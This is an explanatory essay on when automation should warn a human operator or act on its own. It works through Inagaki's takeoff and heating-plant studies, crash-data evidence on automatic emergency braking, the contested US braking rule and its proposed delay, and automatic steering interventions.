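Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the machine's judgment of the traffic and its check on the driver fail independently. This assumption barely matters for braking. If each succeeds 99% of the time, both succeed in 98% to 99% of cases, however their errors are related.

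A less obvious assumption, that the machine detects danger equally well whether or not the driver has noticed it, matters more. Fog, glare and darkness can hide an obstacle from a driver and a camera at the same time. Suppose that half of the dangers that drivers miss arise in such conditions, and that the machine then detects only 60% of them. For all the dangers that drivers miss, D falls from 0.99 to about 0.8. Automatic braking then prevents 79% of the accidents instead of 98%, and a warning prevents 55% instead of 69%. Acting still prevents more accidents than warning, but a designer who measured the detector in all conditions together will have overestimated the benefit of both. A radar whose weaknesses differ from those of human eyes may therefore protect a driver better than a camera with a higher overall score.

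*Systems with Human Monitors* analyzes a model in which a person and an automatic monitor watch partly correlated, noisy signals. Designers usually set the machine's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. The paper shows that this setting is not the best for the person and the machine together, and that their joint performance depends strongly on how the person responds to the alerts. A detector that works well for automatic braking may therefore need a different threshold when it only warns.

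### Fixed behaviour and known costs

The formulas also hold the operator's behavior constant. R is 0.7 whether the last ten alarms were true or false, and unnoticed dangers are as frequent with the system as without it. But drivers who have heard many false warnings may respond to fewer of them, which strengthens the case for acting. Drivers who trust the car to brake may also look away more often, which makes unnoticed dangers more frequent.

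Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, state such assumptions for their own model, which measures how much a person contributes to the outcome of a partly automated task. They assume that the behaviour of the person and the machine is stable over time and fully known, and they do not account for the time each needs. Where these conditions do not hold, they advise treating the calculated values with caution and testing how much the results change when the inputs do.

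In some workplaces the inputs are known. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the ResQu model to a plant where an alert indicates to a control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Going to inspect an empty container costs 750 shekels on average, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the alert sounds and the operator agrees that the container is empty, the chance that any milk is left is 0.00003. Starting the cleaning has an expected cost of about 0.15 shekels, compared with about 750 for an inspection. An inspection would be worthwhile only if the chance of milk remaining were above 13%, so the operator should start the cleaning even when they suspect that the alert is false. By the model's measure, the operator has zero responsibility for the outcome, and a machine that started the cleaning by itself would do just as well.

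Costs and benefits are harder to weigh in road accidents. The harm from unnecessary braking depends on the traffic behind and may fall on someone in the following car, while the benefit of necessary braking goes to the driver who failed to brake. An expected-value calculation adds these together without regard to who bears them. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. A designer could, for instance, set a limit on false activations and then detect as many dangers as possible within it. This avoids assigning a value to a crash, but the designer still has to decide where to set the limit.

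The harm an error can do also changes from one moment to the next. If an airliner's engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors may detect it at once, but as Inagaki describes, the fire bell does not ring until the aircraft has climbed to a certain altitude, for example 400 feet, or until some time, perhaps 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the speed by which the pilots must have decided whether to stop. According to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the bell is delayed because a false alarm can do great harm during takeoff. The sensors need not be any more likely to be wrong on the runway than in cruise, but a pilot who reacts to a false alarm during takeoff may try to stop an aircraft that no longer has enough runway.

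## Should authority shift as the time to decide runs out?

A takeoff is a good test of situation-adaptive autonomy because the time to decide runs out predictably. If an engine fails while the aircraft is accelerating, the pilot can stop on the remaining runway or take off on the engines that still work. Before each takeoff the crew work out a speed, called V1, and they should stop if the engine fails below it and continue otherwise. The rule is simple, but Inagaki points out that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start closing the throttles.

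According to the FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, V1 is both the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to stop and still stay on the runway, and the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose its most critical engine and still take off safely. These limits coincide on the shortest runway permitted for the aircraft's weight. On a long runway they differ, and the crew can use any speed between them. A pilot who is going to stop must have started by V1, so if an engine fails a moment before V1, the pilot should usually continue.

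Pilots sometimes make the wrong choice between stopping and continuing a takeoff. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Inagaki reports that pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000 and that one rejected takeoff in 1,000 ends in an overrun, which is about one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot started to stop above V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of all the overruns by continuing the takeoff or using the right stopping technique.

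### Inagaki's model

Inagaki's model compares expected costs, as in the choice between warning and acting, but here the costs change with speed. An engine-failure alert sounds, and it may be false. The pilot judges it to be true, judges it to be false or cannot tell, and may be mistaken. An unsure pilot follows one of two policies. A trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful pilot assumes that it is working. Inagaki then ranks the expected cost of leaving the decision to a trustful pilot, a distrustful pilot or a computer:

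| When the alert sounds | Who can start to stop by V1 | Ranking by expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Distrustful pilot is best, and the computer is no better than a trustful pilot |
| Nearer V1 | Computer, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Distrustful pilot beats trustful pilot, and the computer's place depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Same as the row above |
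| Even closer to V1 | Nobody | Computer is best, then distrustful pilot, then trustful pilot |

From this Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

At low speed, the pilot presumably does better because they may recognise a false alert, while the computer has to accept the alert as it stands. In the last row, the pilot does worse because they may not realise it is too late to stop. The computer always continues the takeoff there, which in effect prevents a late attempt to stop. Inagaki writes that no pilot would accept a machine that rejected a takeoff while the pilot was trying to continue.

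A simplified comparison shows why the middle rows have no fixed ranking. Suppose the computer stops on every alert and the pilot always continues. Stopping has the same cost whether or not the engine has failed, but continuing is costly only if the alert is true. The computer is the better choice if:

cost of stopping < probability that the alert is true × cost of continuing on a failed engine

If one alert in five is false, stopping is the better choice only when continuing after a true alert would do more than 1.25 times as much harm as stopping. Near V1 on a short runway, the aircraft has little margin whether it stops or continues, so the two harms may be close, and a change in the wind or in the sensor's reliability could change which choice is better.

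The same inequality makes the top row look odd. Far below V1, an aircraft with a failed engine may not have enough runway left to take off, so continuing could do, say, 50 times as much harm as stopping. A distrustful pilot would then do better than a trustful one only if fewer than 2% of the alerts that left the pilot unsure were true, or if the pilot still had time to notice the loss of thrust and stop after all. Inagaki proves that the ranking follows from his assumptions, which a designer would have to check for each aircraft.

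The bands near V1 are also very short. If a pilot needs 1.5 seconds to respond and a computer 0.3, as in the earlier braking example, only the computer can react in time to stop when the alert sounds between 1.5 and 0.3 seconds before V1. In the final 0.3 seconds, neither can. At an acceleration of 4 knots per second, those bands are about 5 knots and 1 knot wide. A computer with authority only where the model always favours it would therefore rarely have anything to do. The argument probably extends to alerts after V1, when it is also too late to stop, which would make such a computer more useful.

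### Telling the pilot what to do

A designer who wants to keep the pilot in charge could improve the alert instead. An "Engine failure" alert leaves the pilot to work out what to do, which is to stop before V1 and continue after it. Inagaki thinks pilots sometimes go wrong at this step. In his model, a pilot given an explicit "Go" message does as well as the computer when it is too late for either to stop. A clearer message does not resolve the case where only the computer can stop in time, because the pilot still has to read it and respond.

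Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than an engine-failure caution. Inagaki later reported that, in experiments by the same three researchers, decisions were more accurate when authority could shift between the human and the automation than when only the messages were improved.

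A likely reason is that the advice goes out of date quickly. An "Abort" message that appears one second before V1 is right when issued but wrong by the time a pilot with a 1.5-second response time has acted on it. Inagaki and colleagues call this property time-fragility. They argue that it may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and they propose a display that shows how long the advice stays valid.

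### Tests on a simulated heating plant

Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh also tested shifting authority on a process that takes longer to go wrong. Inagaki's chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua describes SCARLETT, a simulation of a central heating plant. Thirty computer science students had to keep an apartment at the right temperature by hand while dealing with pipes that leaked or broke. They were supposed to send a repair crew for a leak and shut the plant down for a break. The computer gave them a diagnosis, which was always right for some students, right 90% of the time for others and right 70% of the time for the rest.

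Each student worked in two modes. In the manual mode, the computer gave warnings and advice but did nothing else without a command. In the situation-adaptive mode, it could also send the crew or shut down the plant by itself when it judged this appropriate. Accidents included a reservoir running dry while being heated and escaping water flooding the floor.

There were far more accidents in the manual mode (p = 0.0023). The chapter gives no accident counts, so it is hard to tell how much difference the computer's authority made in practice. Results for the other measures were less one-sided:

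- **False shutdowns.** These became rarer as the warnings became more reliable, and the difference between the two modes depended on that reliability. Inagaki concludes that people should stay in control to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.
- **Lost water.** Students working manually lost less water when the fault was small, especially when the warnings were reliable. When the fault was severe, the situation-adaptive mode did better whether or not the warnings were reliable.

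As in the takeoff result, the computer was most useful when delay did the most harm. But the students had no professional experience with such a plant, and trained operators might have done better in manual mode.

The experiment also led the researchers to propose level 6.5, which has no veto period. Level 6 was the fastest in the steam generator simulation described earlier, which covered the steps needed to shut off the coolant flow in one pipe, such as sending a command to a valve and checking that it had closed. There is time for a veto period in an emergency that lasts minutes, but near V1 it would use up the time that the computer was supposed to save.

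### Trust in a machine that does not wait

Operators also have to accept a machine that takes authority from them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analysed people's ratings of their trust in such automation as they worked with it. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when the person disagreed with it and it was right.

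When the automation acted without letting the person intervene, people continued to trust it if it was 100% reliable. If it was highly but not perfectly reliable, they tended to lower their ratings. Itoh and colleagues conclude that operators need to understand the situation to accept this kind of automation.

That is hard to arrange in the last second before V1. A pilot who is sure that the engine has failed and the aircraft can still stop will think a computer that continues the takeoff is wrong. Experience would not help much either, because at the rates above, a pilot who makes 500 takeoffs a year rejects one about every six years. Most of what pilots know about such a system would have to come from the simulator.

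### When V1 is the wrong speed

The computer's advantage near V1 depends on V1 being correct. The FAA warns that the reference conditions behind V1 may not cover everything that affects a takeoff, such as runway friction or failures other than engine failure.

When a wing-mounted engine fails, the thrust from the other side pushes the aircraft off the centreline. The pilot corrects this with the rudder, which needs airspeed to work. The ground minimum control speed is the lowest speed at which a pilot can lose the critical engine, continue the takeoff and keep the aircraft within 30 feet of the centreline using the rudder alone. V1 may not be set so low that a takeoff could continue after an engine failure below this speed. Manufacturers measure the minimum control speed on a dry runway in calm air.

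Huijbrechts, Koolstra and Mulder (2019), in *Using Vmcg-Limited V1, Controllability Issues on Contaminated Runways and in Crosswind*, examine what happens in worse conditions. On slippery runways, Boeing's procedures often reduce V1 to the lowest value that the minimum control speed allows, which leaves more room to stop. They do this even when the runway is long enough for a higher V1. The researchers, one of whom is a Boeing 737 captain, simulated engine failures in a 737-300 and worked out the lowest speed at which an engine could fail without the aircraft drifting more than 30 feet:

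| Runway and wind | Without nosewheel steering (knots) | With nosewheel steering (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, calm | 107 | 93 |
| Damp, calm | 113 | 109 |
| Flooded, calm | 114 | 113 |
| Dry, 20-knot crosswind | 118 | 108 |
| Dry, 30-knot crosswind | 125 | 116 |

The certified minimum control speed for this aircraft is 107 knots. Adding one second for the pilot to recognise an engine failure gives a V1 of 111 knots. If an engine fails at 108 knots on a flooded runway, the pilot recognises it just after V1 and continues the takeoff, as the rule requires. The aircraft then drifts more than 30 feet sideways, and a drift of 60 feet would take it off the side of most runways. In the simulations, stopping at these speeds caused less drift than continuing.

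This is a serious problem for Inagaki's conclusion, because the error arises in the same narrow range of speeds where he would give the computer authority. A computer that used the published V1 would continue the takeoff, and a pilot who felt the aircraft sliding sideways could not overrule it. Huijbrechts and colleagues suspect that some pilots have saved their aircraft by stopping after V1, and that these cases never reached the accident statistics. If so, the finding that 58% of overruns began above V1 overstates how often pilots are wrong to stop there. But they give no examples, and recommend searching the accident reports for them.

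The simulation covers one type of aircraft and relies on limited data about tyre friction, so the researchers do not think they can calculate an exact safety margin from it. They propose choosing a higher V1 whenever the runway is long enough. A better V1 would restore the case for giving the computer authority, but the computer would have to use a value suited to the wind and runway surface on the day.

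The simulations also cast doubt on Inagaki's model at low speeds, where it gives the pilot plenty of time. An engine failure at low speed swings the aircraft violently because the rudder has little effect, and the pilot has to close the other engine's throttle quickly to stay on the runway. The available time depends on how soon the aircraft reaches the side of the runway, not on V1. Huijbrechts and colleagues think this may explain why an Iran Air Airbus left the runway in Stockholm in 2010 after an engine failure.

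### Why pilots still decide

In airline service the decision remains with the pilots, although Inagaki noted in 2000 that people had discussed automating it. Airlines instead rely on a procedure in which the pilot moves a hand from the thrust levers to the control yoke at V1, which makes a late rejection less likely but still possible. Training also emphasises continuing after V1. This encourages what Inagaki calls the distrustful policy, or "go-mindedness", which does better than the trustful policy at every speed in his model.

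Automating the decision would also address only part of the problem. Engine trouble played a role in 24% of the accidents that followed rejected takeoffs, according to FAA training aid figures cited by Huijbrechts and colleagues. Inagaki notes that a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. A computer would have to tell them apart within the same second or two.

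Some manufacturers have automated the steering instead, with systems that apply rudder as soon as they detect an engine failure. In the 737 simulation, on a dry runway without nosewheel steering, applying the rudder after 0.2 seconds instead of 0.6 cut the speed needed to stay within 30 feet from 111 knots to 97. That 14-knot reduction is twice the 7 knots that a flooded runway added. Such a system takes over a task that people do too slowly, and it does not have to determine whether the pilot should stop.

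## How does automatic emergency braking decide, and does it work?

Airlines leave the decision to stop a takeoff to the pilots, but carmakers let nearly every new car brake on its own. Automatic emergency braking acts when the driver may have only a second or two to respond, and braking is nearly always the correct response. Enough cars have had it for long enough that researchers can measure its effect by counting crashes instead of relying on models.

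### From sensors to brakes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, adopted a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2024. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), a court challenge by the carmakers' trade association, includes the rule's full text. The rule divides a system into three functions. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a likely collision. Crash-imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

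Most systems use a camera, a radar or both. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly but detects shape only crudely, so a steel plate on the road can look like a stopped car. A camera is better at telling cars and people from other objects, but it must estimate distance from images and works less well in darkness, glare and heavy rain.

From these measurements, software predicts whether the car will hit something. Two common measures are:

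- time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed
- required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

Neither is enough by itself. Suppose a system braked whenever a stationary obstacle was 1.5 seconds away. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car would need to slow at only 3.3 m/s², an ordinary firm stop, so the system would often interrupt drivers who were about to brake anyway. At 25 m/s, it would need to slow at 8.3 m/s², slightly more than the car in the earlier worked example can achieve. A designer can avoid this by making the time threshold depend on speed, or by triggering braking based on the required deceleration.

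A car ahead that has only just started to brake is harder to handle. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. If they are 12 metres apart and the front car brakes at 5 m/s², the gap closes in 2.2 seconds if the following car does not brake. A following car that can brake at 8 m/s² has to start within 1.3 seconds to avoid a collision, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds will be too late. The system therefore has to estimate how hard the front car is braking, because it cannot wait for a large closing speed.

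Many systems respond in stages, with a warning, then partial braking, then full braking. Partial braking slows the car and gives the system more time to decide. The car in the worked example, travelling at 25 m/s, has to brake fully once it is 39 metres from the obstacle. If it detects the obstacle at 55 metres and does not brake, it reaches that point in 0.64 seconds. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 55 metres, it does not need full braking for 1.44 seconds, which gives the sensors an extra 0.8 seconds to confirm that the obstacle is real. If it is not, the car has slowed by up to 21 km/h, which is easier for the driver behind to handle than an emergency stop.

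If the driver brakes too lightly, the system adds braking force. In many cars, pressing the accelerator hard or turning the wheel sharply cancels the automatic braking, because it usually means the driver has seen the obstacle and is dealing with it.

At high speed, braking early enough to stop can interfere with a driver who is about to swerve. A car travelling at 25 m/s can stop in time only if it starts braking when the obstacle is at least 1.56 seconds away, but moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes only about 0.9 seconds. The driver can therefore still swerve after it is too late to stop. A system that brakes at 1.56 seconds will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to change lanes. Waiting until 0.9 seconds makes this rare, but the car will then hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s. Below roughly 50 km/h the conflict disappears, because the last chance to steer comes before the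 last chance to brake.

### Rear-end crashes

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which NHTSA and eleven carmakers run. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine of the carmakers with police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. It found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes.

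The researchers did not know how far each car had been driven, so they measured its exposure to traffic by how often other vehicles rear-ended it, which automatic braking should not affect. Suppose cars without the system rear-end another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended, and cars with it do so 51 times for every 100. The system then appears to have prevented 49% of the crashes in which a car rear-ends another vehicle.

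That is the study's actual estimate, after adjustments for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle. A second analysis of the same data, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), breaks the result down by the worst injury in the crash:

| Rear-end crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 |
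|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

The improvement between model years is statistically significant for all crashes but less certain for injuries, where the numbers are smaller. PARTS suggests that the benefit is lower for the worst crashes because many involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. It could not estimate the effect on deaths alone. The systems were also less effective for older drivers, in bad weather and on full-size pickups. PARTS found that they prevented about 4% more crashes for every 1,000-pound decrease in vehicle weight.

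Equipped cars still struck another vehicle from behind in 115,223 of the crashes. If the 49.1% estimate is right, they would have had about 226,000 such crashes without the system, so it prevented around 111,000 crashes in this sample or made them too minor for the police to report.

The method can make a system that brakes on its own look more effective than it is. If a car brakes when it should not and the driver behind runs into it, the crash counts as one in which the equipped car was struck, and the method uses those crashes to measure exposure. A system that prevented 45% of striking crashes but caused 8% more crashes from behind would also produce an estimate of 49%. PARTS cites research that compared the method with crash rates per mile and supports the assumption that the system does not affect how often other vehicles strike the car. The PARTS analysts also knew only whether a car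 left the factory with the system, not whether it was switched on.

Research that measures exposure differently gives similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted how often pickups rear-ended other vehicles per year of registration in 25 states. Pickups with automatic braking did so 43% less often, according to F&I Magazine's *automatic brakes cut crashes studies say*. This method does not use crashes in which a vehicle was struck from behind to measure exposure, but people who buy pickups with the system may drive differently from those who buy them without it.

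Neither PARTS study separates the effect of braking from that of warning, because every car in the sample with automatic braking also had a collision warning. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimated that warnings alone cut rear-end striking crashes by 27%, and warnings combined with automatic braking by 50%. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the ratio of the first reduction to the second, about 0.54, is the probability that a driver responds properly to a warning. This is lower than the 0.7 in the earlier example, which strengthens the case for automatic action. The figure is rough because the cars with warnings alone came from different manufacturers and model years.

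The PARTS results for lane keeping show the same pattern, though the effects are much smaller. A lane-departure warning alone reduced single-car road-departure crashes by 2%, which could easily be chance. Adding a system that steers the car back raised the reduction to about 5%, and to 9% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other systems, so these figures may understate how well lane keeping works when switched on.

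### Pedestrians and darkness

Automatic braking has helped pedestrians much less. PARTS found 8.5% fewer injury crashes in which the front of a single vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). For serious and fatal injuries, the reduction was 10% (1.5% to 17.8%). Newer models appeared to do better, but the samples were too small to be sure.

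IIHS estimated in 2022 that automatic emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Different vehicles and methods may explain part of the gap, but even the higher figure is only about half the reduction in rear-end crashes.

One reason is that a pedestrian may come into view very late. Someone who steps out from behind a parked car, 1.5 metres to the side of a car's path, reaches that path in about 1.1 seconds at walking pace. To stop in time, a car travelling at 50 km/h must start braking about 0.9 seconds before it would otherwise reach the pedestrian, which leaves 0.2 seconds to detect the person, predict where they are going and apply the brakes. At 60 km/h almost no time is left. A system can act earlier only by braking for people who look as if they might step out, most of whom will not.

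Darkness is the other large problem. According to NHTSA's rule, 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The IIHS study behind the 25% to 27% estimate found no evidence that the systems worked on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. PARTS found no significant difference between light conditions for pedestrian crashes, but its sample may have been too small to detect one.

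Automatic emergency braking works best in rear-end crashes, which kill fewer people than pedestrian crashes do, and this limits how many lives it can save. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States, while 6,272 pedestrians died in crashes of all kinds.

### Braking for nothing

There is less evidence on how often the systems brake when they should not. A false activation won't appear in a police report unless someone crashes, and the driver may never tell anyone about it. Recalls and complaints to the regulator show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

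In 2019, Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars because their software could falsely detect an obstacle and brake. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in front of them. The same month, it opened another into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking, mostly while driver assistance was on.

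These figures amount to about one complaint for every 6,000 Hondas and one for every 1,200 Teslas. They are not enough to calculate a false-activation rate, because one complaint may cover a single incident or dozens, and most drivers do not complain to a government agency. When NHTSA extended the Honda investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles in 2024, it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries.

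In 2019, the United States had about 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, or about 9 for every 1,000 of its roughly 250 million light vehicles. If automatic braking prevents half of these crashes, 3 million cars equipped with it would avoid about 13,000 a year. Even if only 1 in 100 crashes caused by false braking were reported to the regulator, the 47 reports would represent 4,700 crashes over several years. By this rough estimate, the systems prevent far more crashes than they cause, though a model with a badly tuned detector could do considerably worse than average.

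Crashes are only part of the cost. Drivers who tire of false activations may switch the system off, and it then prevents nothing.

### The voluntary commitment and the American rule

Automatic braking spread through the American market before any law required it. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit it to at least 95% of their new cars and light trucks. The last deadline, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, fell in 2026, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all twenty met it.

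The promise set a low standard. A car qualified if it slowed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test could therefore qualify. Many current systems do much better, partly because IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024 that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. NHTSA nonetheless argued that only regulation could ensure minimum performance in all vehicles, since the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph.

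Congress had ordered such a regulation in 2021. The result, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), applies to passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA (2024), in its answer to the carmakers' objections, summarises the main requirements:

- The system must warn and brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed between about 6 and 90 mph, and for a pedestrian between about 6 and 45 mph.
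- In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies, including in the dark.
- It must pass two tests for false activation.
- It must detect its own malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and tell the driver.
- It may not have a switch whose only purpose is to turn automatic braking off.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

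The rule requires the car to avoid all contact in the track tests but lets carmakers decide when and how hard it brakes. A carmaker could make these tests easier to pass by having the car brake earlier, and only the false-activation tests directly penalise this. In one, the car drives over a steel plate lying on the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Passing them shows that the system handles two known causes of false braking, but gives little evidence of how often the car will brake wrongly in traffic. A tester would need about 30,000 safe encounters without a false activation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

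### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to relax the rule by allowing contact at up to 10 km/h and letting a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. It argued that NHTSA had found only one car that could avoid contact at every speed and in every scenario, and that even this car had failed some runs of the hardest test.

NHTSA replied that the successful car cost less than the market average and that its makers had not designed it to meet the rule. It also pointed to fast progress in IIHS tests with a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, where the share of cars that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. American law also allows the agency to set standards that force carmakers to develop new technology.

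Both sides have a point about repeated runs. A car with a 99% chance of avoiding contact in each of 30 independent tests still has a 26% chance of failing at least one, so a manufacturer has to aim for reliability well above 99%. But the proposed alternative, which requires a car to pass five of seven runs, would be too lenient, because a car that hits the target in 20% of runs would pass 85% of the time.

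Test speed matters even more. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h, the rule's highest test speed. At 100 km/h it has to start braking 1.7 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, about 0.8 seconds before the driver loses the chance to steer around it. Rising success at 70 km/h does not show that carmakers can meet the rule at 100 km/h without interrupting drivers who are in control. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, who predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

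Rules outside the United States require less at high speed. UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union applies, covers cars at speeds of up to 60 km/h. The system must avoid hitting a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h, and above that it only has to reduce the speed of the impact. The EU has required all new cars to brake automatically for vehicles ahead since July 2024 and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. In a letter to Donald Trump after the 2024 election, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) cited the mismatch with other countries' rules as a reason to reopen the American one.

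### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance sued in January 2025. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* criticised the lawsuit and backed the rule's strong performance requirements. The Trump administration took office three days after the filing and began to review recent regulations. In February the court agreed to put the case on hold. Harris and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the case was still on hold, which left carmakers with a September 2029 deadline that might not last.

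On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison says in the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal also clarifies how much test speeds may vary and sets out a way to check that a system detects its own malfunctions.

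Two and a half years after adopting the rule, the agency is still asking for comments and data on whether the standard is practicable, on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. It may therefore change other parts of the rule as well as the date.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that the industry had more than five years to prepare. It also finds the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking too. It opposes any weakening of the requirements.

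NHTSA estimates that full compliance would save 362 lives a year. On that estimate, the delay could lead to roughly 700 more deaths, because two model years of cars would not meet the standard and would stay on the road for years. The number would be lower if many carmakers met the standard early, and lower still if a rushed system caused crashes of its own or led drivers to switch it off.

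## May a car resist or replace the driver's own steering and pedals?

Automatic braking mostly acts when the driver is doing too little. Other systems interfere with controls the driver is already using, by turning the steering wheel, making it harder to turn, or cutting the power when the driver presses the accelerator. The case for intervening in steering is that, as noted earlier, at high speed a driver can still swerve to avoid a collision after it is too late to brake.

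### Why steering is the later option

A car that swerves hard on a dry road, accelerating sideways at 6 m/s², moves 2 metres (roughly its own width) in √(2 × 2 ÷ 6), or 0.82 seconds, whatever its forward speed. Braking takes longer the faster the car is closing on the obstacle. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the driver must start braking v ÷ 16 seconds before impact, where v is the closing speed in m/s. The two times are equal at 13 m/s, or about 47 km/h, and above that speed the driver can wait longer to swerve than to brake.

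| Closing speed | Latest time to brake (seconds before impact) | Latest time to steer (seconds before impact) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 47 km/h | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 130 km/h | 2.3 | 0.8 |

At 130 km/h, a driver has to start braking more than 80 metres from a stationary obstacle but can still swerve around it from 30 metres away. If a wet road halves the grip, both manoeuvres need more distance, but braking distance increases more. On such a road, at speeds above about 33 km/h, a driver can still steer around the obstacle when it is too late to brake.

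The calculation leaves out what happens after the swerve. When the car has moved 2 metres, it is still travelling sideways at almost 5 m/s. Cancelling that takes another 0.82 seconds and another 2 metres, so the car ends up 4 metres from where it started, which is more than the width of a typical lane. If the car must move over no more than 2 metres and be straight again by the time it reaches the obstacle, it needs 1.15 seconds. Steering can then be left later than braking only above about 67 km/h. The calculation is also valid only if the steering responds instantly, the car does not skid, and the space beside the obstacle is empty.

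### Systems that steer

In the mildest form of evasive steering, the driver starts the swerve and the car helps to steer around the hazard and back into the lane. Euro NCAP (2022), the European crash-testing programme, treats this as a supplement to automatic braking, for impacts that braking alone cannot prevent.

Itoh, Horikome and Inagaki propose a system that turns the wheel by itself if the driver brakes but does not steer. They consider it compatible with human-centred automation, because the driver still decides to avoid the collision.

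A fully automatic system acts without waiting for the driver. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) includes measurements of a swerve that combined steering with braking. Steering and braking share the same grip, but their forces act at right angles, so hard braking can still leave much of it for steering. If the road allows 10 m/s² in total, a car braking at 8 m/s² has 6 m/s² left for steering (8² + 6² = 10²).

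Two other systems keep the car in its lane. One, emergency lane keeping, is for a car that drifts out by accident. *Australian Design Rule 107/00*, a consultation draft from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, would require such a system to warn the driver and correct the car's path. The requirement would apply to new models from November 2027 and to all new vehicles a year later.

Blind-spot intervention is meant for drivers who change lanes on purpose without noticing another vehicle. *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) describes a version that intervenes when the driver turns the steering wheel more than about 2 degrees towards a vehicle that is within 5 metres or would make contact within 2 seconds.

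UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, covers several of these systems under the name "emergency steering function". In March 2018, a UN working party adopted the amendment that introduced the term, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2017). Under the definition reproduced by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the function detects a potential collision and steers the car for a limited time to avoid it or make it less severe. The collision may be with an obstacle ahead, a vehicle drifting towards the car, or a vehicle that the driver is steering or drifting into.

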